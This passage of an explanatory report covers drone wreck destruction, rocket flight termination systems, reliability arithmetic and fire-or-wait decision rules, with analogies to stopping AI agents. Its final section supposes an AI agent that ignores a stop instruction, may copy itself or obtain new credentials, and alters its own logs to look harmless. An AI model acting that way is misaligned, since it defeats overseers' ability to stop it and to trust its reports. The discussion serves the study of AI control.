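4. **Destroy the rest.** The choice is between charges placed by hand and a strike from the air. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, notes that US forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft, including two MC-130 special operations planes lost in Iran in April 2026. A strike is quicker, but it endangers anyone who has gone to look at the wreck.
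5. **Verify the result.** Somebody has to inspect the site, in person or from above, and account for the sensitive parts. The July 2016 statement assured the public that the Reaper was not in enemy hands without explaining how anyone had established this.

Sinking an aircraft is not a sure substitute for these steps. It puts the wreck beyond the reach of most people, but a well-equipped navy can still recover it, as the recovery off Kunsan shows. The protection depends on the depth of the water and on who is willing to search.

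### What investigators lose

The parts an owner wants to destroy may include the ones that would explain the failure. Accident investigators can often still identify a cause without them, but with less certainty. Air Force boards decide causes by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning an explanation only has to be more likely than not.

| Loss | Wreck | Cause that investigators found | What remained uncertain |
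|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Not recovered | Wrongly calibrated control station | Which of two possible calibration errors the crew made |
| July 2016 | Not recovered | Failure of the fuel control unit | Whether a valve or the bellows assembly failed |
| June 2020 | Not recovered | Leak from a fuel heater | No major question reported |
| May 2023 | Not recovered | Mechanical failure inside the engine | Which part failed, and why |
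| 16 December 2024 | Lost at sea | Propeller uncoupled from the engine | Whether a worn retaining ring was responsible |
| August 2025 | Demolished on site | Chafed wire in the fuel control unit | Condition of the actual wire |

The May 2023 case is the clearest example of how losing the wreck can hinder an investigation. Rotating and stationary parts had touched inside the engine. U.S. Air Force investigators identified several mechanical failures that could have caused this, but without the engine they could not determine which one did.

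Fuel control units brought down two of these Reapers, in July 2016 and August 2025, and nobody could open either unit afterwards. In 2016 the engine's maker, Honeywell, reported that it had never seen that type of failure. In 2025 General Atomics, which builds the Reaper, reproduced the recorded fuel-flow pattern in its laboratory by suddenly closing the fuel shutoff valve. It also knew that wires in other units had chafed, which could send a stray voltage to the valve. A chafed wire is therefore a good explanation, though still an inference.

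The missing part also matters for other aircraft. Investigators suspected that the wire was already damaged when mechanics installed the engine, because Honeywell's standard inspection does not include removing the unit's top cover. Examining the wire might have shown whether that inspection was adequate. The retaining ring suspected in the December 2024 loss had a history of excessive wear. Honeywell already replaced it every 3,000 hours, but the engine was only about halfway to its next overhaul. The evidence is on the seabed. If the ring did fail, 3,000 hours may be too long between replacements.

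Removing equipment before demolition does not necessarily save the part that failed, because a team choosing parts for their secrecy may leave it behind. In August 2025, whoever stripped the wreck took the sensitive equipment, but the engineers had no original component to analyse.

The investigations succeeded as far as they did because much of the evidence also existed outside the wreck. Data logs held on the ground recorded the engine's behaviour and the crew's commands. In the November 2015 case, the board could not interview the crew that had received the Reaper, but that crew had typed into a chat channel that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong". With that message, the logs and the original crew's testimony, the board could identify a mistake at the control station without examining the aircraft. Such records are less useful when the fault is inside a component, because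 they show its effects but not which piece failed.

### What a stopped AI agent leaves behind

A stopped drone leaves behind hardware and data, while a stopped AI agent leaves behind mainly stored model weights, credentials and logs, each of which needs to be handled differently.

Credentials are the easiest to deal with, because their owner can revoke a password or key and still keep a record of where the agent used it, so investigators lose little. Revoking them is also urgent, because they can keep working after the agent is gone.

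Logs are the nearest equivalent to a Reaper's flight data, and investigators need them intact. An agent that could write to its own logs might have altered or deleted them, so copies on a separate system are more trustworthy. Sharing the logs widely is risky because they may contain passwords or private information. Cutting a machine's power erases its working memory, which can hold the agent's most recent instructions and results, some of which may never have been logged.

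The conflict between destroying the system and preserving evidence is hardest to resolve for the model's weights. Deleting them prevents anyone from running that copy again, though other copies may exist. But investigators may need to run the same model under controlled conditions to find out why the agent did not stop. Unlike the parts of a wreck, the weights can be duplicated exactly, so the owner can wipe the compromised machine and keep one copy offline for the investigation. Because that copy is still a working model, the owner has to guard it against theft.

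## Destruct systems built in before launch

The fighter crews sent after the Hellcat, the balloon and the Reaper had to use whatever weapon their aircraft carried. Launch operators cannot count on a fighter catching a rocket as it accelerates towards space, so they build a destruct system into the rocket. Some landmines also contain a mechanism that destroys them after a set time. Designers of both systems must meet published reliability requirements.

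### From the limit lines to the charge

The US military's test ranges share a set of requirements, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). It treats the flight termination system as one part of a flight safety system that also tracks the vehicle and receives data from it.

Before the flight, safety analysts mark the areas they have to protect and calculate how far the vehicle may stray before somebody has to destroy it. Debris keeps moving after a rocket breaks up, so the limits have to lie well short of any protected area. The analysts also allow for the time needed for tracking data to arrive, a safety officer to react, a transmitter to send the command and the onboard equipment to respond. The FAA's *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025), a draft guidance document for commercial launches, requires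 operators to specify the onboard part of this delay and to make it repeatable. A slower system can still be safe, but the limits then have to move closer to the planned path, which can rule out some trajectories or launches in strong winds.

Tracking has to be independent of the rocket's guidance system, because a rocket with faulty guidance may leave its course while its own data show it on course. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required a separate tracking source to validate guidance data before anyone used them to decide whether to destroy the rocket.

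A safety officer on the ground or a computer on the vehicle then compares the track with the limits. To destroy the rocket, an officer sends two radio commands, one to arm the system and one to fire it, and the receiver ignores the second unless it has already accepted the first. The range's own safety staff normally operate the console, rather than the organisation launching the rocket, which keeps the power to end the flight away from the people who want it to succeed.

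Two onboard chains of equipment carry the destruct command, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. Designers place them as far apart as they can, ideally on opposite sides of the vehicle, and mount the components facing different ways so that one fire or shock is less likely to disable both. The system also has to work when other vehicle systems have failed, unlike the emergency mission of the Predator that crashed in January 2016.

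The system's method of ending thrust depends on the propellant. A solid-fuel motor cannot be shut off once it is burning, so a charge splits its casing to release the pressure. On the Space Shuttle's boosters, the charge was designed to cut the casing along 70 per cent of the motor's length. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, valves can cut off the flow to the engines, or charges can rupture the tanks and disperse the propellant. The Range Commanders Council allows shutdown alone if the risk from an intact rocket hitting the ground is acceptable. The charges must not detonate the propellant, and termination must be irreversible once it begins.

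A rocket stage that breaks loose early could keep flying. If it could reach a protected area and has no complete command system of its own, it needs a destruct device that senses the separation and fires. The equipment may disarm itself only once the stage has reached orbit or can no longer reach a populated area, and only after at least two different conditions, such as flight time and altitude, have been met.

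### A safety officer or an onboard computer

In command destruct, a person decides to destroy the vehicle and sends the order by radio. Autonomous destruct instead relies on an onboard computer, which operators load with limits before launch. The computer fires the destruct system if the vehicle crosses those limits or behaves erratically. NASA and the US Space Force now use autonomous systems as standard on space launches. On the test ranges, an autonomous system may replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

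| | Command destruct | Autonomous destruct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Safety officer on the ground | Computer on the vehicle |
| Needs during flight | Tracking data on the ground and a radio path to the vehicle | At least two independent tracking sources |
| Causes of delay | Data, displays, human reaction, transmission, onboard equipment | Data, processing, onboard equipment |
| Room for judgement | Officer can weigh unexpected circumstances | Only the rules loaded before launch |
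| Main weaknesses | Lost radio link; signals from the wrong transmitter | Software errors; wrong limits; bad tracking data |

An autonomous destruct system needs no radio link and doesn't have to wait for a person to react, but it depends much more on software. Two computers that run the same faulty program can make the same mistake at the same moment. The standard therefore requires independent checks of the code and forbids hidden functions. Designers must also plan for hardware faults that corrupt the program, even by a single bit in memory.

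Either type can include a fail-safe, which ends the flight when the destruct system is about to stop working. The fail-safe can be triggered by a loss of power or by losing the command link for longer than a set time. An AI agent whose access expired unless somebody renewed it would follow the same principle.

A fail-safe makes accidental destruction more likely, because a flat battery can end an otherwise normal flight. Designers can reduce this risk by connecting two fail-safe units so that neither fires until both detect a fault. However, a unit that fails to detect a real fault will then stop the other from firing. The standard limits the consequences of such a failure by forbidding any fail-safe to interfere with a command from the ground or a decision by the onboard computer.

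### What 0.999 at 95% confidence means

The Range Commanders Council requires destruct systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, which means operators should be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000 uses.

The FAA draft bases the requirement on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. When that number exceeds 0.01 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator needs a highly reliable flight safety system of the kind used on the ranges. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.900 at the same confidence is enough. At or below 0.001, the operator does not need a flight safety system. Destroying a healthy rocket also counts against a system's reliability.

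Proving 0.999 by trials alone would be hopeless. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim 95% confidence, the testers need a run of successes so long that a system no better than 0.999 would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

Demonstrating the higher reliability standard would take 2,995 tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 4,740. For the lower standard of 0.900, the same formula gives 29 tests, which is feasible for a small component but not for a whole rocket.

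Engineers rely on design rules and tests of the destruct system's parts. They first test sample components under harsher conditions than they expect in flight, then discard them. Under the range standard, a typical electronic unit must survive 24 cycles between −34°C and 71°C, as well as shock and vibration beyond the predicted levels. Each unit that will fly goes through a milder version of these tests to expose manufacturing defects. Shortly before launch, operators test the whole chain in its final configuration. The FAA draft allows this test no earlier than 14 days before the first planned launch date, and operators must repeat it if anyone disconnects a cable or lightning strikes.

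The range standard treats compliance with all these steps as meeting the 0.999 requirement. That is reasonable, but the figure is a prediction rather than a measured success rate. In the lower tier, for example, the FAA draft says one to three sample units are typically enough. Three successes in a row would show, at 95% confidence, only that reliability exceeds about 37%. The case for 0.900 therefore also depends on the severity of the tests and on engineers' knowledge of how such parts fail. This approach is better suited to finding a weak solder joint than a wrong assumption about what it takes to destroy the vehicle.

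### The April 2023 Starship flight

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Boca Chica, Texas. MyRGV (2023), a Texas news site, reported that five of the booster's 33 engines were not working, the two stages failed to separate, and the rocket spun out of control. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) wrote that the autonomous system had issued a destruct command and that the rocket broke up "after an unexpected delay".

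The FAA letter does not say how long the delay lasted. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the system took roughly 40 seconds to rupture the propellant tanks, which he called "way too long". Gizmodo's *SpaceX Struggled to Destroy Its Failing Starship Rocket* also places the 40 seconds between the command and the explosion. BusinessLIVE's *SpaceX Starship probe in US ends with 63 regulatory fixes* (2023) instead says the command itself came about 40 seconds late. Musk's account is more likely to be right, since the letter also puts the delay after the command.

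Most US ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between a command and the termination action. The rocket's 40-second delay was 160 times as long, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. If the charges fired promptly but the tanks did not rupture, the equipment could have met the time limit even though the rocket flew on. Similarly, the Canadian balloon stayed up after its cutters severed the cable on command.

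A delay this long makes the flight limits less reliable, because analysts calculate them before launch from the expected activation time. Starship broke up over the Gulf of Mexico, but the same delay could have been far more dangerous if it had been heading towards a town.

Starship is liquid-fuelled, yet it tumbled for some time on that flight without breaking up. The FAA draft notes that losing the destruct system in a failure is typically less of a concern on a liquid-fuelled rocket than on a solid-fuelled one, because the liquid-fuelled rocket tends to break up anyway. The operator of a very large rocket would need good evidence before relying on this.

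The FAA required SpaceX to investigate the failure under its oversight and accepted the resulting list of 63 corrective actions. These included more analysis and testing of the destruct system, along with changes to prevent leaks and fires and strengthen the launch pad. The existing licence covered only one launch. Before flying again, SpaceX had to apply for a modified licence and show that it had carried out the corrective actions directly related to public safety.

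SpaceX later said it had an "enhanced and requalified" flight termination system, BusinessLIVE reported. Musk published a spreadsheet of the 63 corrective actions and said six could wait until after the second flight, according to SpaceRef's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Completed All Corrective Actions for Next Starship Launch*. The FAA did not release the investigation report, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge why the tanks held for so long.

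### When two channels share a cause

If Starship's charges were too weak for its tanks, a second set of the same charges in the same position might also have been too weak. Duplicating a safeguard helps much less when a single cause can make both copies fail.

Suppose each of two destruct channels fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

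Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a software error or a fire. These shared failures occur 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each channel, are independent and coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of the time. Both channels therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

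| Arrangement | Probability that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1% |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.01% |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | About 0.11% |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared | About 0.10% |
| Two channels, a twentieth of failures shared | About 0.06% |

Adding a third channel hardly helps because the shared cause disables it too. Halving the share of failures that the channels have in common helps much more. A reliability standard of 0.999 allows a failure rate of 0.1%, so in this example two independent channels pass easily, while two channels that share a tenth of their failures just miss. The same arithmetic applies to two ways of stopping an AI agent that both depend on one login system.

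Nobody knows precisely what fraction of failures the channels share, because common-cause failures are rare and testing one channel at a time may never reveal them. Physically separating the equipment protects against fire and shock, but not against an error in software that both channels use. A backup that works on a different principle offers better protection, and an arms-control treaty requires one for certain landmines.

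### Landmines that destroy themselves

An army that scatters mines from aircraft or by artillery may have thousands of them on the ground and cannot call them back, whereas a rocket's destruct system has to stop only one vehicle that people are watching. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, therefore requires anti-personnel mines delivered this way to have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup feature that deactivates any mine that fails to destroy itself.

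The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) defines self-destruction as an automatic mechanism that destroys the munition, and self-deactivation as making the mine inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a component it needs, such as a battery. The treaty's technical annex sets the limits for both. According to a Polish explanatory memorandum in the legal database INFORLEX, at least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still be active after 120 days.

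Out of 1,000 mines, then, up to 100 may fail to destroy themselves, but no more than one may still work after 120 days. If 100 fail, the backup has to deactivate at least 99 of them, so it may fail in at most 1% of the remaining cases:

0.001 / 0.10 = 0.01

If only 5% of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in 2% of those and the mines will still meet the overall limit.

The 1% figure applies to mines whose first mechanism has already failed, and these may be in worse condition than the rest. A manufacturer that tested the backup only in undamaged mines could therefore overestimate how well it would work. But a backup that relies on the battery running down has an advantage over a second explosive device, because a flat battery that prevents an electronic mine from destroying itself can also leave the mine unable to fire.

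The rules are weaker for other mines. Soldiers may place by hand anti-personnel mines that lack these mechanisms if they fence, mark and monitor the area and clear it before leaving. They don't need the fence and markings for certain mines that throw fragments in one direction, if they use them for no more than 72 hours, stay close and keep civilians out. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that all mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have both mechanisms, but the treaty text requires them only "to the extent feasible" for remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines.

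Even with full compliance, ten out of 10,000 scattered mines could still be active after 120 days, and someone walking through the area could not tell which ones. A deactivated mine still contains its explosive. Under the treaty, the party that laid the mines remains responsible for them, and they must be cleared after the fighting ends.

### Healthy vehicles destroyed by mistake

Built-in destruct equipment, with its two receivers, two batteries and wiring, adds weight and leaves less room for fuel or payload, especially in small vehicles. The range standard allows designers of small vehicles to request an exemption from the requirement for physically separate duplicates where space is limited. The equipment can also fire by accident, which can do far more harm than the added weight and lost space.

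On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force reconnaissance drone, was flying a simulated mission over the California desert alongside a crewed F-16 when it rolled onto its back at about 640 kilometres per hour and dived into the ground. Its termination system had worked as designed. TIME's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the drone shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a "death spiral".

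The command had come from another Air Force team, which was testing the termination signal for a different flight. The aviation journalist Guy Norris quotes the programme manager as saying that the drone was flying high enough to pick up the signal from more than 250 kilometres away. According to FlightGlobal, the transmitter was at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and the loss was $45 million. The Air Force required teams to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and the two bases were in different areas.

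In this case, the termination equipment was built correctly, and the failure came from how two organisations shared the radio spectrum. Testing the drone by itself would not have revealed the problem. A second receiver on board would not have helped either, because it would have picked up the same command.

NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes another loss, during a flight from Kodiak, Alaska. The missile was flying normally and within all its safety limits when its destruct system fired. Operators were transferring control of the destruct receiver from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft at the time. Handovers are also risky for ordinary control. The Reaper lost in November 2015 went out of control as soon as a second crew took over.

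These two cases do not give a rate of accidental firing, which would require knowing how many flights carried such systems without trouble. They help explain why the rules require protection against both kinds of error. Separate arm and fire commands make accidental destruction less likely, but every extra condition for firing adds another way for the system to fail when operators need to destroy the vehicle.

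### A trigger that an enemy could use

The Global Hawk responded to a signal from a distant transmitter whose operators did not know the aircraft was tuned to their frequency. An enemy who learned the right signal could try to send it deliberately.

Older US systems offered limited protection. A NASA briefing describes two common types. One used three audio tones in a simple sequence, and the other used a pattern of eleven characters that was "secure but not encrypted". The loss of the Global Hawk helped prompt work on an enhanced system. The 2025 edition of the range standard drops the sections on eleven-character receivers.

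Autonomous destruct removes the radio trigger, although an attacker might still try to feed the computer false position data. If a vehicle has a fail-safe that destroys it when it loses the command link, an enemy can destroy it by jamming the link, without knowing the destruct code. This risk may be acceptable over a test range, where the operators can control access and monitor frequencies, but a drone over hostile territory is much more exposed. A remote switch for disabling AI chips would also need protection against anyone else who might gain control of it.

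### Why large drones often carry no explosive charge

A drone can have a termination system without explosives. The Global Hawk's system used only the engine and the control surfaces. The Range Commanders Council notes that for aircraft, moving the control surfaces to end controlled flight "may be more desirable than using explosives". An aircraft needs its wings and controls to stay up, so a command that puts it into a spin can end the flight without breaking it apart.

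On the test ranges, a drone with an autopilot must have a termination path that is independent of its normal control link and that the link cannot override. The requirement also covers crewed aircraft converted into targets, like the Hellcat that flew over Los Angeles in 1956. An independent termination system might have brought the Hellcat down over the Pacific before it turned towards the city.

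These rules apply to test ranges and do not establish what a Reaper carries on a combat mission. The Air Force's decision to send an F-15E in 2009 suggests that the operators had no working way to end that flight remotely. The aircraft may have lacked termination equipment, or the equipment may have failed.

There are also practical reasons not to put explosives on drones, although none is an official explanation. A drone flies many missions, so ground crews would have to work around the charge repeatedly. The range standard already requires a barrier or another positive means to keep destruct explosives from firing by accident, and at least three separate safeguards for hazardous autonomous systems. Crews can often crash a failing drone on purpose without an explosive charge, as they did in several of the Reaper losses.

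Operators are much more likely to recover a drone that has lost its link than a rocket heading for a city. The Navy regained control of the Fire Scout that strayed towards Washington in 2010. If losing the link had automatically triggered an explosive charge, the Navy would have lost the aircraft and scattered debris over Maryland.

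## Deciding whether to fire or wait

A commander with a fighter in range of a runaway drone has to weigh a nearly certain loss against one that may never happen. Firing destroys the drone and may drop debris on somebody. Holding fire may cost nothing, or the drone may hit a building. A simple rule for comparing the two needs four estimates:

- *p*, the chance that the runaway causes serious harm if everyone leaves it alone
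- *L*, the size of that harm
- *q*, the chance that an attempt to destroy the runaway works
- *C*, the cost of the attempt, including debris and the lost system

Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. An attempt costs C and fails with probability 1 − q, in which case the original danger remains. Firing is therefore better when C + (1 − q) × p × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × q × L > C

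Suppose that C is $30 million, L is $1 billion and q is 0.9. These numbers, like all the inputs in the worked examples below, are illustrative. Firing is better than doing nothing if p is greater than 30 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 3.3%. The threshold moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| C | L | q | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1 billion | 0.9 | 3.3% |
| $30 million | $1 billion | 0.3 | 10% |
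| $30 million | $100 million | 0.9 | 33% |
| $5 million | $1 billion | 0.9 | 0.6% |

The last row matters because C should include only losses that firing adds. If nobody can recover the drone, it will crash when its fuel runs out, so its price is lost whether or not anyone fires. C is then mostly the cost of the missile and the debris, which makes the case for firing stronger than the drone's price suggests.

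The rule has limits even for aircraft. L puts a money value on deaths, which many people would refuse to do. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million, though a government might pay much more than that to rule out a disaster. And it assumes that a failed attempt leaves the danger unchanged, but the Scorpion crews over California in 1956 missed with all 208 rockets and started several fires.

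### What waiting is worth

Commanders can also delay firing. Control may return in the meantime, which would save the drone, but the chance to fire may pass.

Let r be the chance that control returns during the wait, and s the chance that, if it does not, the opportunity to fire is gone by the end. Here p means the chance of serious harm if control never returns. Assuming the drone does no damage during the wait itself, waiting is better than firing now when:

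r × F > (1 − r) × s × B

F is the full expected cost of firing, C + (1 − q) × p × L. B is the amount by which firing beats doing nothing, p × q × L − C. The left side is the expected saving from not having to fire, and the right side is the expected loss from being too late.

With the earlier numbers and a p of 10%, F is $40 million and B is $60 million. If control has a 20% chance of returning, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of missing the opportunity to fire is below about 17%. If p is only 5%, that limit rises to 58%. A commander therefore loses little by waiting when the case for firing is marginal, but should fire while it is still possible when the case is strong.

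Waiting until the aircraft is over open country can also reduce C, because debris does less damage there than over a town. But operators cannot rely on regaining control while they wait. In 2009, the Reaper's controller regained control only after the missile had hit.

### The time budget

The time available for all this is the distance to the boundary divided by the runaway's speed. A drone flying at 300 km/h towards a border 150 km away will cross it in 30 minutes. Four steps have to fit into that time:

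| Step | What happens | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the drone is following neither its commands nor its lost-link procedure | 4 minutes |
| Diagnosis | The crew tries other links and control stations and works out what still responds | 8 minutes |
| Authorisation | Someone with the legal power to order a shot hears the case and decides | 5 minutes |
| Execution | A fighter reaches the drone and fires | 10 minutes |

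The steps take 27 of the 30 minutes available. The drone flies 5 km a minute and may keep flying for several kilometres after a hit, so a 10 km safety margin takes up another two minutes. With only one minute left, a slow telephone call would delay the shot until the drone had crossed the border.

The easiest way to save time is to launch the fighter as soon as somebody detects the problem, since launching it doesn't commit anyone to firing. The fighter can then fly towards the drone while the crew is still trying to restore the link, which frees most of the ten minutes allotted to execution for recovery.

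### The Fire Scout: 20 minutes without control

The Navy lost contact with its Fire Scout helicopter drone about 75 minutes into a test flight on 2 August 2010, according to FlightGlobal. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts the drone about 40 miles (64 km) from Washington. Operators regained control after about 20 minutes, before the military had scrambled any F-16s, AVweb reported.

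Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was in charge of defending US airspace, later said that the Pentagon was "not close" to shooting the drone down. Malenic's *Northcom Chief Eyes Light-Attack Planes For Homeland Role* quotes him as saying that commanders were "going through all the decision calculus" when they learned that the operators had regained control. Winnefeld also wanted to avoid a shoot-down over a populated area, and said that the fast F-16 was not ideal for every such task.

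The rule supports holding fire here. Debris falling on suburbs would have made C high, and r was substantial because the operators still had another ground control station to try. They probably also had time to wait. If the drone flew its 32 km in the wrong direction during those 20 minutes, it was averaging about 96 km/h and was still about 40 minutes from the city.

The Fire Scout had already entered restricted airspace by then, so a commander who treated that line as the deadline would have been too late. But crossing it was poor evidence of danger, since aircraft had strayed into the restricted area roughly twice a day since September 2001, according to FAA figures cited by CBS News. A time budget should use the place where harm begins as its boundary. That place may be the line itself when the line is a state border, but usually not when the line is drawn around a city.

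Waiting saved the aircraft and caused no reported damage.

### The airship: a safeguard without batteries

On 28 October 2015, a helium-filled Army surveillance airship broke away from its mooring at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It was 74 metres long and trailed about two kilometres of heavy cable. *Detached Military Aerostat Lands* (2015), a statement by NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, says the airship broke loose at about 12:20 pm, climbed to 16,000 feet and came down in Pennsylvania at about 4 pm.

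Two armed F-16s followed the airship, but a NORAD spokesman said their pilots never considered shooting (Schogol, 2015, *Runaway Army blimp goes down in Pennsylvania*). Officials feared that the airship would drag its cable across a city or a power plant, or collide with an aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Runaway blimp crash-lands after wild chase by F-16s* (2015). It had no remote controls, so r was close to zero and there was little point in waiting for control to return.

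A low q is a better reason to hold fire. In 1998, two Canadian fighters fired about 1,000 rounds at a research balloon without bringing it down, and a large helium airship might have been just as hard to stop. The airship was already losing helium, and even a successful shot would have dropped it and its cable on whatever lay below.

Waiting did allow the cable to hit power lines, which cut off about 27,000 customers, most of them for a few hours (Rubinkam, 2015, *State police using shotguns to deflate runaway blimp*). Nobody was hurt. The airship had apparently struck the first lines by about 2 pm, so a shoot-down would have had to work within roughly 100 minutes to prevent the power cuts.

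The Army could have avoided the choice. The airship carried a device that should have deflated it within a couple of miles if the cable broke, but nobody had installed the device's batteries, according to *The Pentagon's Rampaging Surveillance Blimp Will Fly Again* (Dillow, 2016). The blowers, which pump in air to keep an airship's shape, did have emergency batteries. The U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017) notes that the blowers were still running in the last pictures taken of the airship.

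The airship was also harder to track than it needed to be. Its transponder did not switch on, because the FAA had earlier told the programme to turn the transponders off. On the day, the military asked the public to report sightings.

### The Shadow: a decision nobody faced

The Army launched a Shadow reconnaissance drone from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017 and lost its link to the drone soon after takeoff. Soldiers searched the area but didn't find it, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and broken up nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, missing a wing. A Fort Huachuca spokeswoman told Stars and Stripes that it had flown about 630 miles (just over 1,000 km), essentially all of it outside the Army's control.

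The Army did not know that it had a runaway, so the time budget failed at its first step and the Army never made a decision to hold fire. Assumptions about range may have contributed. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* describes the Shadow as a short-range system that can fly about 134 miles, but also says it can stay in the air for eight or nine hours. A search for a lost drone has to cover the distance it can fly on its remaining fuel, which may be several times its normal operating range.

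The flight injured nobody and damaged an Army drone worth about $1.5 million. For a 450-pound (about 200 kg) aircraft over thinly populated country, p × L would usually be too small to justify a missile, but it would not be zero. In 2009 another Shadow went out of control and crashed into the offices of a major political party in Mosul, Iraq, without hurting anyone, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). Fort Huachuca is also close to the Mexican border, and a Shadow that flew south might have left the country before anybody started looking for it.

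Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, told The Register that a soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would not keep walking until he reached Colorado. A person would notice that something had gone wrong and stop, but the Shadow drone kept flying. The only people who could have noticed that it was still in the air were searching for its wreckage in Arizona.

Nobody was hurt in any of the three incidents, but that is only weak evidence that waiting is safe. The airship cable that cut power lines could have fallen on a road. The decision to hold fire over Maryland was sound given what commanders knew at the time, and would have been just as sound if the drone had later hit a house.

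### Shooting the wrong aircraft

The rule assumes that the shooter has the right target. In February 2026, US soldiers used a laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, a Texas town on the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which had launched it without notifying the military task force assigned to the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

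This was a mistake of the same kind as the shooting of the American Reaper in Syria in December 2024. No report suggests that CBP had lost control of the drone, so it was not a runaway. The Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone* quotes a joint statement in which the agencies involved said the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace.

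The soldiers had some reason to be suspicious. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone* (2026) reports that officials had told Congress that sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. Where most unannounced drones belong to smugglers, assuming that the next one does too will usually be right. It will be wrong whenever a friendly agency forgets to announce a flight, and the soldiers could not have corrected that error by watching the drone more closely, because the information they needed was in another agency's flight plans. In 2010, by contrast, the FAA knew that the stray Fire Scout was a Navy aircraft.

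It was the second mistaken laser firing that month. CBP personnel near El Paso had already fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon at what turned out to be metallic party balloons. DefenseScoop reported that they shot the target down, while the Associated Press reported that they hit nothing. The FAA responded by ordering a ten-day halt to all flights at El Paso's airport, but lifted the order after about eight hours (Shepardson, 2026, *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*). DroneXL (2026) counted 14 cancelled flights.

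The FAA complained that the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment before the laser went into use, according to a letter from US Senator Duckworth (2026) asking for an investigation. After the Fort Hancock shot, the FAA widened an existing flight restriction there until 24 June. Altman and Newdick (2026) report in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* that the wider restriction did not affect commercial flights.

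C should also include the cost of closures like these and the risk of hitting something else. If an attempt has a 1% chance of bringing down an airliner, and that would cost $1 billion, the risk adds $10 million to C. In the first example, this raises the threshold for firing from 3.3% to 4.4%.

In March 2026, the Pentagon and the FAA tested an automatic lock that stops the laser from firing when it detects signals from other aircraft. During the test, the laser shut off unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles from the range. The two agencies then signed a safety agreement, and the FAA (2026) concluded that the lasers posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. CBS News (2026) reported that by early September the military had shot down 11 suspicious drones with the laser in less than two weeks and was coordinating regularly with the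 FAA.

The lock protects airliners well because they broadcast their position. It would protect a small government drone only if that drone also sent a signal the laser could recognise. Protecting other friendly drones still depends on one agency telling another what it is flying.

### Where the rule fails for AI agents

Commanders can roughly estimate p and L for a drone because they know its weight, its weapons, its fuel and what lies along its path. There is no good equivalent to this information for an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop. The agent might be stuck in a harmless loop or breaking into a hospital's network, and there is no long record of similar cases from which to estimate how often each happens.

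Suppose informed estimates of p range from 0.01% to 10%, and estimates of L from $10 million to $100 billion. Then p × L lies between $1,000 and $10 billion. If stopping the agent costs $30 million, the rule favours stopping it under some of these estimates and waiting under others, so the decision depends on whose estimates the organisation believes.

The time available is no easier to estimate. An agent isn't approaching a border at a known distance or using up a measurable supply of fuel. The deadline might be when it obtains a new password or copies itself to another machine, and its operators may not find out until afterwards.

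The agent may influence the evidence, which is a harder problem. Unlike a drone with a broken receiver, which does not adjust its flight path to look harmless, an agent that can write to its own logs or reports on its own progress could make p look lower than it is.

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Investigators think there is a 5% chance that an agent will cause serious harm, and they check its logs for warning signs. They believe that a harmful agent's logs would look suspicious 90% of the time and a harmless agent's 10% of the time. The logs look clean. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of harm falls to:

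(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

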